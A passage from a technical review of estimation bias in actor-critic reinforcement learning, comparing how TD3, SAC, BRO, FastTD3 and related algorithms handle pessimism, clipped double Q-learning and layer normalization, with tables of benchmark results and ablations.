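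### TD3's estimates are often too low

Saglam and colleagues measured TD3's bias on six simulated control tasks over a million steps, using the tuned version of the code that Fujimoto had released by 2021. The critics' estimates started above the true returns and fell below them as the agent explored more widely. The gap then kept growing on Ant, where the true values kept rising, but became roughly constant on Humanoid, Swimmer and BipedalWalker once the true values stopped changing. The paper shows the size of the bias only as curves, so the results are better evidence for its direction and timing than for its amount.

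Their remedy adds a third critic. Its target uses

$$\min\big(\max(Q_1, Q_2),\, Q_3\big)$$

in place of the minimum of two. With scores of 52, 47 and 50, the target uses 50, where TD3's first two critics would give 47. If all three critics have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, this rule is too low by $0.28s$ on average, exactly half of the $0.56s$ for the minimum of two. On some tasks the measured bias almost vanished, and on others slightly more than half of TD3's underestimation remained. The new algorithm matched or beat TD3's returns on all 12 tasks that they tested.

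Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Continuous Control with Double Actors and Regularized Critics*, found the same contrast on Walker2d. They sampled 1,000 states from the replay buffer and ran the current policy from each. DDPG's estimates were too high and TD3's were too low. The scale of the error plot reaches 800 for DDPG and −200 for TD3. A robot that earns 4,000 over 1,000 steps averages 4 per step, which gives a discounted return of about 400 at a discount factor of 0.99, so errors near the ends of those scales would be large compared with the values themselves.

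One variant of TD3 adds a second actor to try to correct TD3's underestimation. It takes the lower of the two critics' scores for each actor's proposed action, then uses the higher of those two results in the target. If the critics score the first actor's action 52 and 47 and the second actor's action 50 and 49, the target uses 49. This raised both the value estimates and the returns on Walker2d. On a scale where DDPG's average final score over the standard robot tasks is 100, TD3 reached 245 and the version with two actors reached 291. Adding a penalty that keeps the two critics close together, and mixing some of the lower result into the target, raised the score to 331.

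The higher scores may not come from less biased values, because the second actor also changes exploration. The agent takes whichever actor's action the critics rate higher. Lyu and colleagues tested this by giving DDPG a second actor only for exploration and leaving its training target unchanged. In a small world with a poor gold mine near the start and a rich one further away, the version with two actors visited the rich mine much more often over 40 runs and earned much more.

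Another remedy, softmax deep double deterministic policy gradients (SD3, 2020), replaces TD3's averaging over nearby actions with a weighted average in which an action's weight grows exponentially with its score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, list it among the methods designed to correct TD3's underestimation. If three noisy next actions score 10, 8 and 6, target policy smoothing gives 8 on average, while softmax weights of $e^{10}$, $e^8$ and $e^6$ give 9.7.

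Saglam, Lyu and their colleagues all measured the bias to motivate a new algorithm, as did the SD3 paper, so they had a reason to show tasks where TD3 underestimates. The agreement between the two sets of measurements is still some evidence of the bias, because the researchers used different tasks and starting states, and their remedies addressed partly different causes.

### How much pessimism works best

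In *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning for Continous Control Reinforcement Learning*, Turcato, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2024) tested whether underestimation always hurts, in which case a less pessimistic target would always help. They changed only the rule that combines TD3's two critics in the target, comparing the minimum, the maximum, the average, and the estimate of one critic picked at random for each episode, with 10 random seeds per task.

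On Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, the minimum gave the highest returns and the maximum the lowest. On Reacher, a simple arm, and Swimmer, a snake-like robot, the order reversed. The average and the random choice usually fell between the two extremes and hardly differed.

Turcato and colleagues explain the reversal with a small problem. An agent can stop for a reward of 0 or go on to a second state, where it gets a random reward that varies by up to 5 around its average. Going on is correct when that average is +1 and wrong when it is −1. In their runs, taking the minimum of the value estimates worked poorly when the average was +1, and taking the maximum worked poorly when it was −1.

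After nine visits to the second state, an estimate of its value has a standard error of about 0.96. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that two critics have independent errors of this size. When the average reward is +1, the lower estimate is above 0 only 72% of the time, compared with 85% for a single critic and 98% for the higher estimate. When the average is −1, the agent wrongly goes on 2% of the time with the lower estimate, 15% with one critic and 28% with the higher one. The real critics shared their data, so the differences would be smaller. An agent that wrongly stops also collects no more rewards from the second state, so it cannot correct a low estimate.

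Overestimation therefore helps when the uncertain parts of a task are also rewarding, and underestimation helps when they are not. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different mechanism. Their algorithms use one weight to mix a minimum over two critics with a less pessimistic estimate for a second actor's action. Changing the weight shifted the measured bias predictably, and the best setting varied by environment.

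Özalp's experiments vary pessimism in finer steps, with one critic instead of two. That critic outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and both the target and the actor's update use $\mu - \beta\sigma$. Özalp's $\beta$ cannot be compared directly with TD3's value of 1, because $\sigma$ describes how much the critic's one-step targets vary, not how much two critics disagree. The table gives scores at the end of training, averaged across five seeds after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

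| Task | $\beta = 0$ | $0.125$ | $0.25$ | $0.375$ | $0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,264 | 7,083 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| BipedalWalker | 172 | 125 | 263 | 308 | 305 |
| BipedalWalker, hard terrain | 62 | 119 | 43 | 0 | −60 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
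| LunarLander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |
| Swimmer | 104 | 94 | 70 | 54 | 46 |
| Walker2d | 4,299 | 6,306 | 5,842 | 5,795 | 5,539 |

Hopper scored highest with the most pessimism. HalfCheetah, LunarLander and Swimmer scored highest with none, and the other tasks with an intermediate amount. Hopper's score fell by two thirds from its best without pessimism, and HalfCheetah's fell by almost half with the maximum amount. For the same two-legged walker, the best amount of pessimism was 0.375 on ordinary terrain and 0.125 on hard terrain.

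Özalp also compared the critic's predictions with returns at each setting. More pessimism shifted the error downwards, as intended. On Ant, BipedalWalker, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d, scores were worse where the error tended to be positive. On the other four tasks, they were worse where it was strongly negative. These results connect the direction of the bias with performance more directly than most other studies do. But they do not isolate the penalty's effect on the critic's targets, because the penalty also changes the function the actor maximizes. In tasks with random wind or terrain, the penalty makes the agent avoid risk, which can lower its average return even when its value estimates are accurate.

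Some of Özalp's findings agree with those of Turcato and colleagues, although the algorithms differ. In both studies, optimism worked better on Swimmer and pessimism worked better on Hopper. This agreement makes it less likely that the differences between tasks are due to chance.

Özalp reports that the single-critic algorithm beat a version that takes the minimum of two critics on every task except BipedalWalker, but the single-critic scores use the best pessimism setting for each task. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.25 across all nine tasks, the single-critic algorithm would beat the two-critic version on only four, and with $\beta$ fixed at 0.125, on five.

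Gao and colleagues randomize the size of the pessimism penalty. Their critic also outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the algorithm subtracts $|\epsilon|\sigma$ from the mean, where $\epsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with variance $\mu$ (a setting, not the critic's mean). The average penalty is $\sigma\sqrt{2\mu/\pi}$. On Walker2d, with 10 seeds and 2 million steps, learning improved steadily for $\mu$ between 0.6 and 1.2, or average penalties of 0.62 to 0.87 standard deviations. At $\mu = 1.4$, or 0.94 standard deviations, training became unstable. The algorithm also takes the minimum of two critics in its target, so these penalties add to the pessimism of clipped double Q-learning. This wide usable range comes from one task, and the same values may not work on others.

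Gao and colleagues also added random rewards, averaging 1, on one in 50 training steps. SAC then did worse on HalfCheetah and Ant but better on Hopper, where they suggest the resulting overestimation encouraged exploration. Their explanation is uncertain because the added reward averages only 0.02 per step, which raises a discounted value by only about 2.

### Changing the amount during training

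A penalty setting that suits one task may also stop suiting it as the policy improves. At first, the critics have little data and the actor can exploit large errors. Later, when the estimates are already too low, the same penalty increases the error.

Optimistic Actor-Critic (Ciosek et al., 2019) instead uses pessimistic value estimates for the target and optimistic ones for exploration. It does not determine how pessimistic the target should be at a given time.

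Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (2021) changes the amount of pessimism during training by treating the choice as a bandit problem, in which the algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying options against repeating the best one so far. Generalized Pessimism Learning, from the paper *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjusts the penalty to keep the expected bias at zero. According to Özalp, it treats the penalty as the multiplier on a constraint, which rises while the estimates are too high and falls while they are too low. Its accuracy depends on how well the algorithm can estimate the bias during training, when it cannot run 1,000 test episodes at every step.

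The algorithm that Turcato and colleagues propose chooses between the minimum and the maximum at the start of each episode. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm stores one number for each rule, initially zero.
2. At the start of an episode, it usually picks the rule with the higher number, but sometimes picks at random. The chance of a random pick starts at 90% and shrinks by 1% with each choice.
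3. It trains both critics with the chosen rule throughout the episode.
4. It moves that rule's number a quarter of the way towards the total reward of the episode.
5. After 1,500 episodes, it raises the chance of a random pick to 90% again, because the better rule may have changed.

By the end of training, the algorithm had settled on the minimum on Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, but it still sometimes used the maximum on the other tasks. Its average best score was 145 on Swimmer, compared with 97 for TD3, and 5,649 on Ant, compared with 4,873. The two were level on Humanoid.

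However, an episode's total reward is weak evidence of how well the chosen rule works. An episode of 1,000 steps gives the critics 1,000 updates and the actor 500, so the reward mostly reflects what the networks had learned before the rule was chosen. Returns also rise during training, which tends to make the most recently used rule look better.

A separate comparison gives some evidence that the best rule changes during training. Turcato and colleagues tested a version that tries both rules early on and then favours the minimum. It beat standard TD3 on Ant, even though the minimum had been the best fixed rule there, but improved only slightly on Swimmer. Some early overestimation may therefore help on a task that later needs pessimism, but mixing the rules also makes early training more varied, which alone could help exploration.

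*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction to the critic's target that depends on the stage of training. The algorithm searches several candidate next actions for one that looks better than the usual target action, then applies the correction. Its size depends on how much the critics agree and on a factor $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ runs from 0 to 1 over a chosen period of training, so the factor is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. The experiments do not compare this schedule with a constant one, so it is unclear whether the middle of training is the best time for the correction. Removing the part that depends on the critics' reliability lowered returns, averaged over tasks, by 8.7% when the underlying algorithm was SAC and by 5.1% when it was TD3.

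Zou and colleagues also varied the penalty on disagreement between critics. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the learning curves were close together for all the values they tried, but no single value was best on both. Their algorithm is less sensitive to the penalty than Özalp's, probably because the penalty only helps rank candidate actions and has a limited effect on the target.

These experiments give stronger support for adjusting pessimism to the task than to the stage of training. Four groups found that the best setting differs between tasks, and two of them agree on whether more or less pessimism works better on some of the tasks. The evidence on training stages comes mostly from algorithms that adapt in several ways at once.

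### Disagreement as a warning of error

All methods that use two critics assume that the critics disagree more where they are more wrong. Zou and colleagues illustrate this with a single state in which an action $a$ between −1 and 1 is worth $1 - a^2$. The first critic has a false bump of height 0.45 at $a = 0.55$, and the second has one of height 0.225 there. Ignoring small random noise, the critics score that action at 1.15 and 0.92, while its true value is 0.70. Both score the correct action, 0, at 1.

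Ranking actions by the critics' average gives 1.04 at the bump and 1 at the correct action, so the bump ranks first. Subtracting the full distance between the critics lowers the score at the bump to 0.81 and leaves the correct action at 1. In 300 simulations of this problem by Zou and colleagues, the penalty brought the chosen actions much closer to the correct one. Using a third critic to evaluate the action, without the penalty, removed most of the bias in the target but did not improve the choice of action.

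If both critics had bumps of 0.45, both would output 1.15 and the penalty would be zero. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add a fixed minimum uncertainty when the algorithm decides how many candidate actions to keep. The algorithm then discards alternatives more slowly, but it still cannot identify which action both critics are wrong about.

In *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two critics to predict the whole distribution of possible returns, not just the average. They worked mainly with fixed datasets, where the agent cannot try actions to correct its critics. On one puzzle task, they compared the critics' disagreement with the size of their prediction errors as the actions moved away from the data. The two had a rank correlation of 0.943, where 1 would mean that they rise in exactly the same order.

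That result is strong but probably rests on few points. A rank correlation over six points with one neighbouring pair out of order is 0.943. The other warning signal tested, the share of predicted returns above what the dataset makes plausible, scored 0.886, the value for two such pairs. Both correlations therefore seem to compare six levels of shift in the actions rather than many individual predictions. Disagreement appears to rise with error as actions become less familiar, but the correlation does not show that disagreement can identify the individual actions a critic overrates.

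On the same task, Li and colleagues tested pessimism by giving high predicted returns less weight. A fixed reduction lowered overestimation, but making it stronger eventually reduced the agent's success rate. They then set the strength based on the critics' disagreement, which lowered overestimation from 0.380 to 0.165 and raised final success from 49.0% to 51.5%. The reduction in overestimation is much clearer than the gain in success, which is small next to the variation between training runs, an average of about 6 percentage points on tasks of this type.

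The main experiments averaged the two critics in the target, with no pessimism. A separate network trained on the dataset proposed the actions that the critics compared. Restricting the candidate actions this way gives the agent fewer chances to choose badly overrated ones, which may be why the algorithm worked without taking the minimum of the critics. TD3's actor, by contrast, can move to any action the critic scores highly.

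### When underestimation is systematic

TD3 should consistently underestimate returns once its actor no longer gains much from new false peaks in the critics' estimates, as long as the critics still disagree about the actions it takes. Early in training, the actor still gains from these peaks, and the critics that Saglam and colleagues measured did overestimate at that stage. Later, every target subtracts half the difference between the two critics' estimates from their average, and bootstrapping carries this reduction back to earlier states.

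The same mechanism explains why the gap settles on some tasks and grows on others. If the policy and the critics' disagreement stay about the same, the accumulated loss approaches a fixed amount. If the disagreement grows along with the values, as Saglam and colleagues argue it did on Ant, the loss keeps growing too. Part of the gap on Ant may come from targets that lag an improving policy. But the lag calculated earlier is only about 4% of the final value, and adding a third critic to the target would not reduce it. The third critic did reduce the bias, on some tasks by about as much as the formula for independent errors predicts, so taking the minimum of the critics is more likely to be the main cause.

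Underestimation is less certain when the two critics make the same mistakes, because taking the minimum then lowers the estimate only slightly and the actor can still find actions that both critics overrate. Underestimation also depends on the task, and six or seven tasks from papers that propose remedies are not enough to establish how common it is.

Consistent underestimation does not necessarily lower returns. Gao and colleagues found that ALH, a variant of TD3 that makes value estimates more conservative, underestimated much more than TD3 on Hopper and BipedalWalker. Its average return on Hopper was slightly lower than TD3's (3,130 against 3,216), a difference well within the variation between runs. On BipedalWalker it was higher (315 against 265). An actor can therefore learn a better policy from a critic whose estimates are further from the real returns. This is not evidence that underestimation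 itself helps, because ALH also changes the information that the actor receives.

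## Experiments that remove or replace each fix

An actor's returns can improve even as its critic's estimates become less accurate, so measuring the critic's bias does not show how much each fix contributes to performance. Researchers test this more directly with ablations, in which they remove or replace one component of an algorithm, keep the rest and compare the returns.

### TD3 against its rivals in 2018

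Fujimoto and colleagues compared TD3 with other algorithms on seven simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym, the standard benchmark at the time. They trained each algorithm for a million steps per run, with 10 random seeds per task. Every 5,000 steps, they ran the actor for 10 episodes without exploration noise and averaged the scores. Newer algorithms have long surpassed these results, which now matter mainly as history and for what they show about the individual fixes.

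The table gives the best average score each algorithm reached. Standard DDPG is OpenAI's implementation. Retuned DDPG has TD3's networks and settings but none of its three fixes. The other algorithms are an early version of SAC, and PPO, TRPO and ACKTR, which learn only from fresh data.

| Task | TD3 | Retuned DDPG | Standard DDPG | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,637 | 8,577 | 3,306 | 2,347 (SAC) |
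| Hopper | 3,564 | 1,860 | 2,020 | 2,997 (SAC) |
| Walker2d | 4,683 | 3,098 | 1,844 | 3,318 (PPO) |
| Ant | 4,372 | 889 | 1,005 | 1,822 (ACKTR) |
| Reacher | −3.60 | −4.01 | −6.51 | −4.26 (ACKTR) |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 (several) |
| Inverted double pendulum | 9,337 | 8,370 | 9,356 | 9,082 (ACKTR) |

The comparison with SAC was uneven because Fujimoto and colleagues ran SAC with one update per environment step, to match TD3, while SAC's developers had used four for their published results.

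Retuning DDPG accounts for much of TD3's lead over the standard version on HalfCheetah. It raised the score by 5,271 points, and the three fixes added another 1,060. The retuned version has an actor learning rate ten times higher, target networks that move five times faster, larger batches and no penalty on large critic weights. On Hopper and Ant, the same changes made DDPG slightly worse, so TD3's advantage there must come from the fixes.

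### What each fix contributed

For the ablations, Fujimoto and colleagues averaged the last 10 evaluations of each run instead of taking the best score, so TD3's numbers differ slightly from those above.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without CDQ | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
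| TD3 without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with CDQ | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| Retuned DDPG with smoothing | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |
| Retuned DDPG with delayed updates | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |
| TD3 with DQ-AC in place of CDQ | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| TD3 with DDQN-AC in place of CDQ | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

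Removing clipped double Q-learning hurt performance the most. Ant's score fell by 80%, and Hopper's and Walker2d's by about 44%. Removing either target policy smoothing or delayed policy updates lowered Hopper's score by about 27% but had much less effect on the other robots.

Many of the smaller differences could be chance. The ablation table gives no measure of spread, but TD3's benchmark scores had standard deviations of 859 on HalfCheetah, 115 on Hopper, 540 on Walker2d and 1,000 on Ant. If the other versions varied as much, the difference between two averages of 10 runs has a standard error of about 380, 50, 240 and 450. HalfCheetah's gain of 260 from dropping CDQ and Ant's loss from dropping the delay can't then be distinguished from noise, but the losses from dropping CDQ on the other three robots are large enough that they can.

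Adding CDQ to retuned DDPG lowered the return on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470, a drop that is also too large to dismiss. This fits Özalp's later finding that agents scored highest on HalfCheetah with no pessimism. With smoothing and delayed updates in place, CDQ lowered the return there by only 260 points. Perhaps those two fixes steady the targets, so that the critics disagree less and taking the minimum of their estimates lowers the target less. This explanation is untested, because the ablations recorded returns but not how much the critics disagreed.

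### Why single additions often did little

Fujimoto and colleagues wrote that adding one fix alone made little difference in most cases. That is true of smoothing and the delay, but CDQ is an exception on two robots. Adding it alone to retuned DDPG gave 90% of full TD3's improvement on Ant and 73% on Walker2d.

The fixes depend most on one another in Hopper. Adding each fix alone changed the score by +72, −154 and +403, a total of 321 points, while adding all three together raised it by 2,243. Versions with one fix scored between 908 and 1,465, those with two between 1,837 and 2,407, and the full algorithm 3,305.

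A likely reason is that each fix deals with a different error, so the actor can still exploit the others. Taking the minimum does little about errors that both critics share, smoothing does little about errors that cover a wide range of actions, and delayed updates do little about inflated targets. One remaining false peak in the critic's estimates is enough to mislead the actor, and on Hopper a bad action can greatly lower the score because the episode ends when the robot falls. This account fits the scores, but Fujimoto and colleagues did not examine the actions that the weaker versions chose.

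### Replacing the minimum with plain double Q-learning

The two double Q-learning variants kept smoothing and delayed updates, so TD3 without CDQ is the right baseline for them. On Ant, the methods that reduced overestimation more scored higher. DDQN-AC, which overestimated about as much as DDPG, scored 1,092. DQ-AC, which reduced the bias somewhat, scored 2,446, and CDQ, which reduced it most, scored 4,185. This is the best evidence in the table that CDQ helped by reducing overestimation.

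The order differs on the other robots. DDQN-AC beat DQ-AC on Hopper and, by a small margin, on Walker2d, and its 10,307 on HalfCheetah is the highest score of all. DQ-AC also trains two actors, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the target.

Removing CDQ removes both the second critic and the minimum, and no row of the table averages two critics. A second critic could help just by making the targets less noisy, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum. Turcato and colleagues later compared the minimum with the average in TD3, and the minimum did better on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Pessimism itself therefore helped on those robots, at least with the kind of network that TD3 uses.

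### Layer normalization limits the critic's scores

TD3's critics are plain networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. This makes their output piecewise linear. Beyond the data, the output continues along the last linear piece, so if it slopes upward there, it keeps rising as the input moves further in that direction.

The limits on each action keep this rise finite, but it can be larger when there are more joints. If each of the $m$ action components runs from −1 to 1, opposite corners of the action space are $2\sqrt{m}$ apart, or about 3.5 for Hopper, which has 3 components, and 12.3 for a simulated dog with 38. A buffer of recorded actions covers a much smaller fraction of the larger space.

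Layer normalization rescales the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ inside a layer so that they have mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}}.$$

The rescaled vector always has length $\sqrt n$, and the ReLU step can only shorten it. If the critic's score is a weighted sum of the result, with weights $w$ and an offset $b$, then

$$|Q(s,a)| \le \sqrt{n}\,\|w\| + |b|$$

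for every state and action. With 256 units and weights of length 5, no score can exceed 80 by more than the offset, however unfamiliar the action. Many implementations also learn a scale and offset for each unit, which changes the size of the limit but keeps it finite.

Layer normalization limits the critic's values only loosely. The weights must be large enough for the critic to represent the true values, so the critic can also produce false peaks of similar size, and the weights can grow during training. Layer normalization therefore restrains extreme extrapolation but does not specifically prevent a small false peak near the correct action.

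Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations*, make a similar argument for the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. In a two-layer ReLU network, the gap between the outputs for two inputs can grow without limit as the inputs move apart, but with tanh the gap is bounded. Their algorithm combines tanh with layer normalization. They worried that this would make it too conservative, so they also gave it a less pessimistic target.

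### Sixty-four versions of SAC

In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, the researchers tested layer normalization and CDQ in the same experiment, using SAC. They drew on three groups of methods:

- **Changes to the critic's target:** CDQ and two methods that adjust pessimism during training, Tactical Optimism and Pessimism and Generalized Pessimism Learning.
- **Changes to the critic's network:** layer normalization, spectral normalization (which limits how much a layer can stretch its input) and weight decay (which shrinks the weights).
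- **Methods for keeping the network able to learn:** full resets of the weights at intervals, a different activation function and an optimizer that seeks flatter regions of the loss.

Each version used one method or none from each group, which gives $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ versions. The researchers trained every version with 10 seeds on each of 14 tasks, at replay ratios of 2 and 16 updates per environment step, for a total of 17,920 runs. Half the tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, mostly simulated bodies that hop, walk or run. The other half came from Meta-World, where a robot arm hammers, pushes or pulls objects.

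The researchers measured overestimation by subtracting the average return of five rollouts from the critic's estimate. Layer normalization lowered it more than CDQ did. Spectral normalization and resets also did better than the methods designed to reduce overestimation. Taking the minimum of two critics lowers the estimate only where they disagree, while layer normalization limits each critic separately and so works even when both make the same mistake.

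The returns followed a similar pattern. Adding a pessimistic target usually lowered the score of a version that already had a method from either of the other groups. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism was an exception on the DeepMind Control tasks. It switches between the minimum and the average during training, so it can turn pessimism off.

CDQ generally helped on DeepMind Control's locomotion tasks but significantly lowered scores on Meta-World's manipulation tasks. It also hurt performance on two of the locomotion tasks, Quadruped Run and Hopper Hop. Layer normalization or resets fixed this on Quadruped Run but not on Hopper Hop.

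Pessimism may work poorly for manipulation because the arm has to discover that touching an object leads to reward. The minimum gives low values to states that the critics have had little training on, which early in training include those where the arm first makes contact. The direction of the bias also mattered little on Meta-World. On most tasks, the successful runs formed two clusters, one with overestimates and the other with underestimates of similar size.

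The effect of layer normalization also varied by task. It was the best method on the two dog tasks, which plain SAC could hardly learn, but it did very poorly on Meta-World, where spectral normalization worked better. In a small extra test on learning from images, with three seeds, it roughly halved the score on one task (173 to 88), lowered it slightly on another (727 to 680) and raised it on a third (75 to 116).

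These results may not carry over to TD3 directly, because SAC uses the minimum in the actor's update as well as in the target.

### BRO averages its critics

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) built on these findings in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*. Their algorithm, BRO, is a version of SAC with a critic of about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size. It applies layer normalization after each layer, shrinks and periodically resets the weights, and makes 10 updates per environment step. Both its target and its actor update use the average of the two critics. A separate actor, trained on that average plus a bonus for disagreement between the critics, collects the data.

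Nauman and colleagues then put CDQ back, which lowered BRO's performance substantially. The only other changes with comparable effects were shrinking the critic to the usual size and cutting the updates to one per step.

The test covered 10 tasks with 10 seeds each, and the choice of tasks probably made the effect larger. Half were Meta-World manipulation tasks, and four of the ten (Hopper Hop, Push, Coffee-Push and Hand-Insert) were among the tasks where CDQ in particular had appeared harmful in the earlier SAC experiments. The result is strong evidence against CDQ for this mixture of tasks and weaker evidence for locomotion alone.

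Nauman and colleagues also compared three critic networks on the dog tasks. All three used BRO's averaged target, so none had the protection of the minimum. The table gives the final return and the averages of the other measures over training.

| Critic network | Final return | Mean estimated value | Size of the critic's gradient | Error against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's network, with layer normalization | 763.5 | 58 | 35.5 | 0.38 |
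| Network with spectral normalization | 73.5 | 154 | 88 | 43,100 |
| Plain network | 167 | 120,000 | 96,100 | 60,300,000 |

DeepMind Control tasks give rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted return cannot exceed 100, excluding SAC's bonus for varied actions. The plain network's average estimate was 1,200 times that limit, while the average estimate from BRO's own network stayed within it.

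The spectral network's value estimates stayed moderate, averaging 154, but their errors against the target were very large. The network earned the lowest return of the three, less than half the plain network's. Keeping the average estimate in a reasonable range was therefore not enough for learning.

Layer normalization was not enough either. When Nauman and colleagues put BRO's critic network into standard SAC, which keeps CDQ's minimum, the best version reached about 25% of the maximum score, compared with more than 90% for BRO. BRO's resets, weight decay and optimistic exploration account for some of that gap, so it doesn't measure how much CDQ alone lowers the score.

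### The minimum against the average in 2025

Seo and colleagues tested the case that BRO leaves open, critics without layer normalization, using FastTD3, which trains simulated humanoids in 128 to several thousand copies of the environment at once. Without layer normalization, using the minimum of the two critics' estimates generally worked better than using their average. They used only three runs per setting, too few to conclude much about any single task.

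Adding layer normalization and extra connections between layers slowed FastTD3's training and brought no significant gain. Seo and colleagues suggest that the many parallel environments supply such varied and recent data that the critic needs to extrapolate less. If so, taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates remained useful even where the critics should have extrapolated least.

In their later work on humanoids with all joints active, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) reversed this preference. They found that layer normalization stabilized training on these harder tasks and that averaging the two critics' estimates then worked better than taking the minimum. They report this benefit for both FastTD3 and FastSAC, its SAC counterpart, but show learning curves only for FastSAC, on a Unitree G1 humanoid walking over rough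 terrain. They also reduced weight decay from 0.1 to 0.001 and changed the exploration settings and action limits, so layer normalization was only one of several differences from the earlier study.

Further evidence for the minimum comes from researchers who had an alternative of their own. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, proposed a target that mixes ordinary and double Q-learning. The mix leans towards double Q-learning where the predicted returns are widely spread, which they take as a sign of likely overestimation. They tried four targets in a version of SAC whose critic predicts a distribution of returns:

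- a single critic
- plain double estimation, in which each critic learns from the other's scores
- their mixture of those two
- CDQ

On five simulated robot tasks with 10 seeds each, CDQ performed best by a wide margin. The mixture beat the single critic and plain double estimation. Döring and colleagues had expected the mixture to do worse than CDQ and included the test for completeness. They used networks from a standard software library, which have no layer normalization by default. The ranking agrees with TD3's 2018 results on Ant, where plain double Q-learning also performed much worse than CDQ.

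The next table compares these experiments and shows whether each critic could predict only returns within a preset range. The critics in FastTD3 and FastSAC have this limit. They assign probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns and average the returns using those probabilities as weights, so their estimates cannot fall outside the range.

| Algorithm | Layer normalization | Preset range for returns | Result |
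|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (2018) | No | No | Minimum beat a single critic on three of four robots |
| SAC in the ADDQ tests (2025) | No | No | Minimum beat a single critic and plain double estimation |
| FastTD3 (May 2025) | No | Yes | Minimum generally beat the average |
| BRO (2024) | Yes | No | Average beat the minimum |
| FastSAC (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Average beat the minimum |

In these five cases, layer normalization predicts which target does better and the preset range does not.

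### Evidence from 2026

*FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) complicates the rule that layer normalization should replace the minimum, because its algorithm uses both and performs well. On a benchmark whose simulated humanoid has 61 action components, its final returns were 1.8 times FastTD3's on a basketball task and 3.5 times on a difficult balancing task. FastDSAC also changes how the agent explores and how the critic represents returns, so these results don't show that the minimum helped, only that a strong algorithm can use both.

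Xue and colleagues argue that critics extrapolate especially badly in such large action spaces, and that taking the minimum of the critics' estimates is often too weak to keep the actor from exploiting the errors. They applied layer normalization only on the humanoid with 61 action components, where it was important for stable training, because training was stable without it on robots with fewer than 30.

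*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026), a study of SAC on Walker2d, found that layer normalization can also lower return. The researchers trained 32 seeds with both a plain critic and a normalized one, at four updates per environment step. An automatic monitor for dangerous growth in value estimates flagged 17 of the plain runs and none of the normalized ones. If layer normalization made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 65,000 experiments.

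In the 15 pairs where the monitor flagged neither run, however, the normalized critic ended with about a third of the plain critic's return. Estimates grew more slowly with layer normalization in 31 of the 32 pairs, but part of that difference may reflect worse policies, since an actor that learns more slowly also has lower true values. The runs lasted only 80,000 steps, so layer normalization may only have delayed learning. The study did not vary the minimum over the two critics, but it shows that a critic can be less prone to divergence and still train a worse actor.

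### Was runaway extrapolation what the actors exploited?

One explanation fits much of this evidence. Plain critics give very high scores to actions far from their data, the actor moves towards those actions, and bootstrapping spreads the inflated values. Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates removes part of the inflation. Layer normalization limits how high the scores can go, so the actor has much less error to exploit. Even with layer normalization, taking the minimum still makes the estimates too low, because small disagreements between the critics add up.

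The explanation is convincing for critics like the plain network on the dog tasks. Its average estimate of 120,000, where the maximum is 100, can only come from runaway estimates, and the network with layer normalization avoided them without any pessimism. The evidence is weaker for ordinary tasks, where critics err by tens or hundreds rather than by a factor of a thousand.

FastTD3 is the clearest difficulty because taking the minimum of the two critics still helped, even though its value estimates cannot leave a preset range and so cannot grow without limit. That range may have been wide enough for the actor to exploit large errors inside it. Even so, layer normalization seems to do more than limit the critic's output.

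It may also make the critic easier to train. On the dog tasks, the size of the critic's gradient correlated more closely with returns than overestimation did. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* suggests that overestimation predicts performance only once more basic problems, such as a network losing its ability to learn, are under control. Overestimation and large gradients are hard to separate because each can cause the other. Inflated targets produce large errors and therefore large gradients, which can disturb the weights enough to inflate the estimates.

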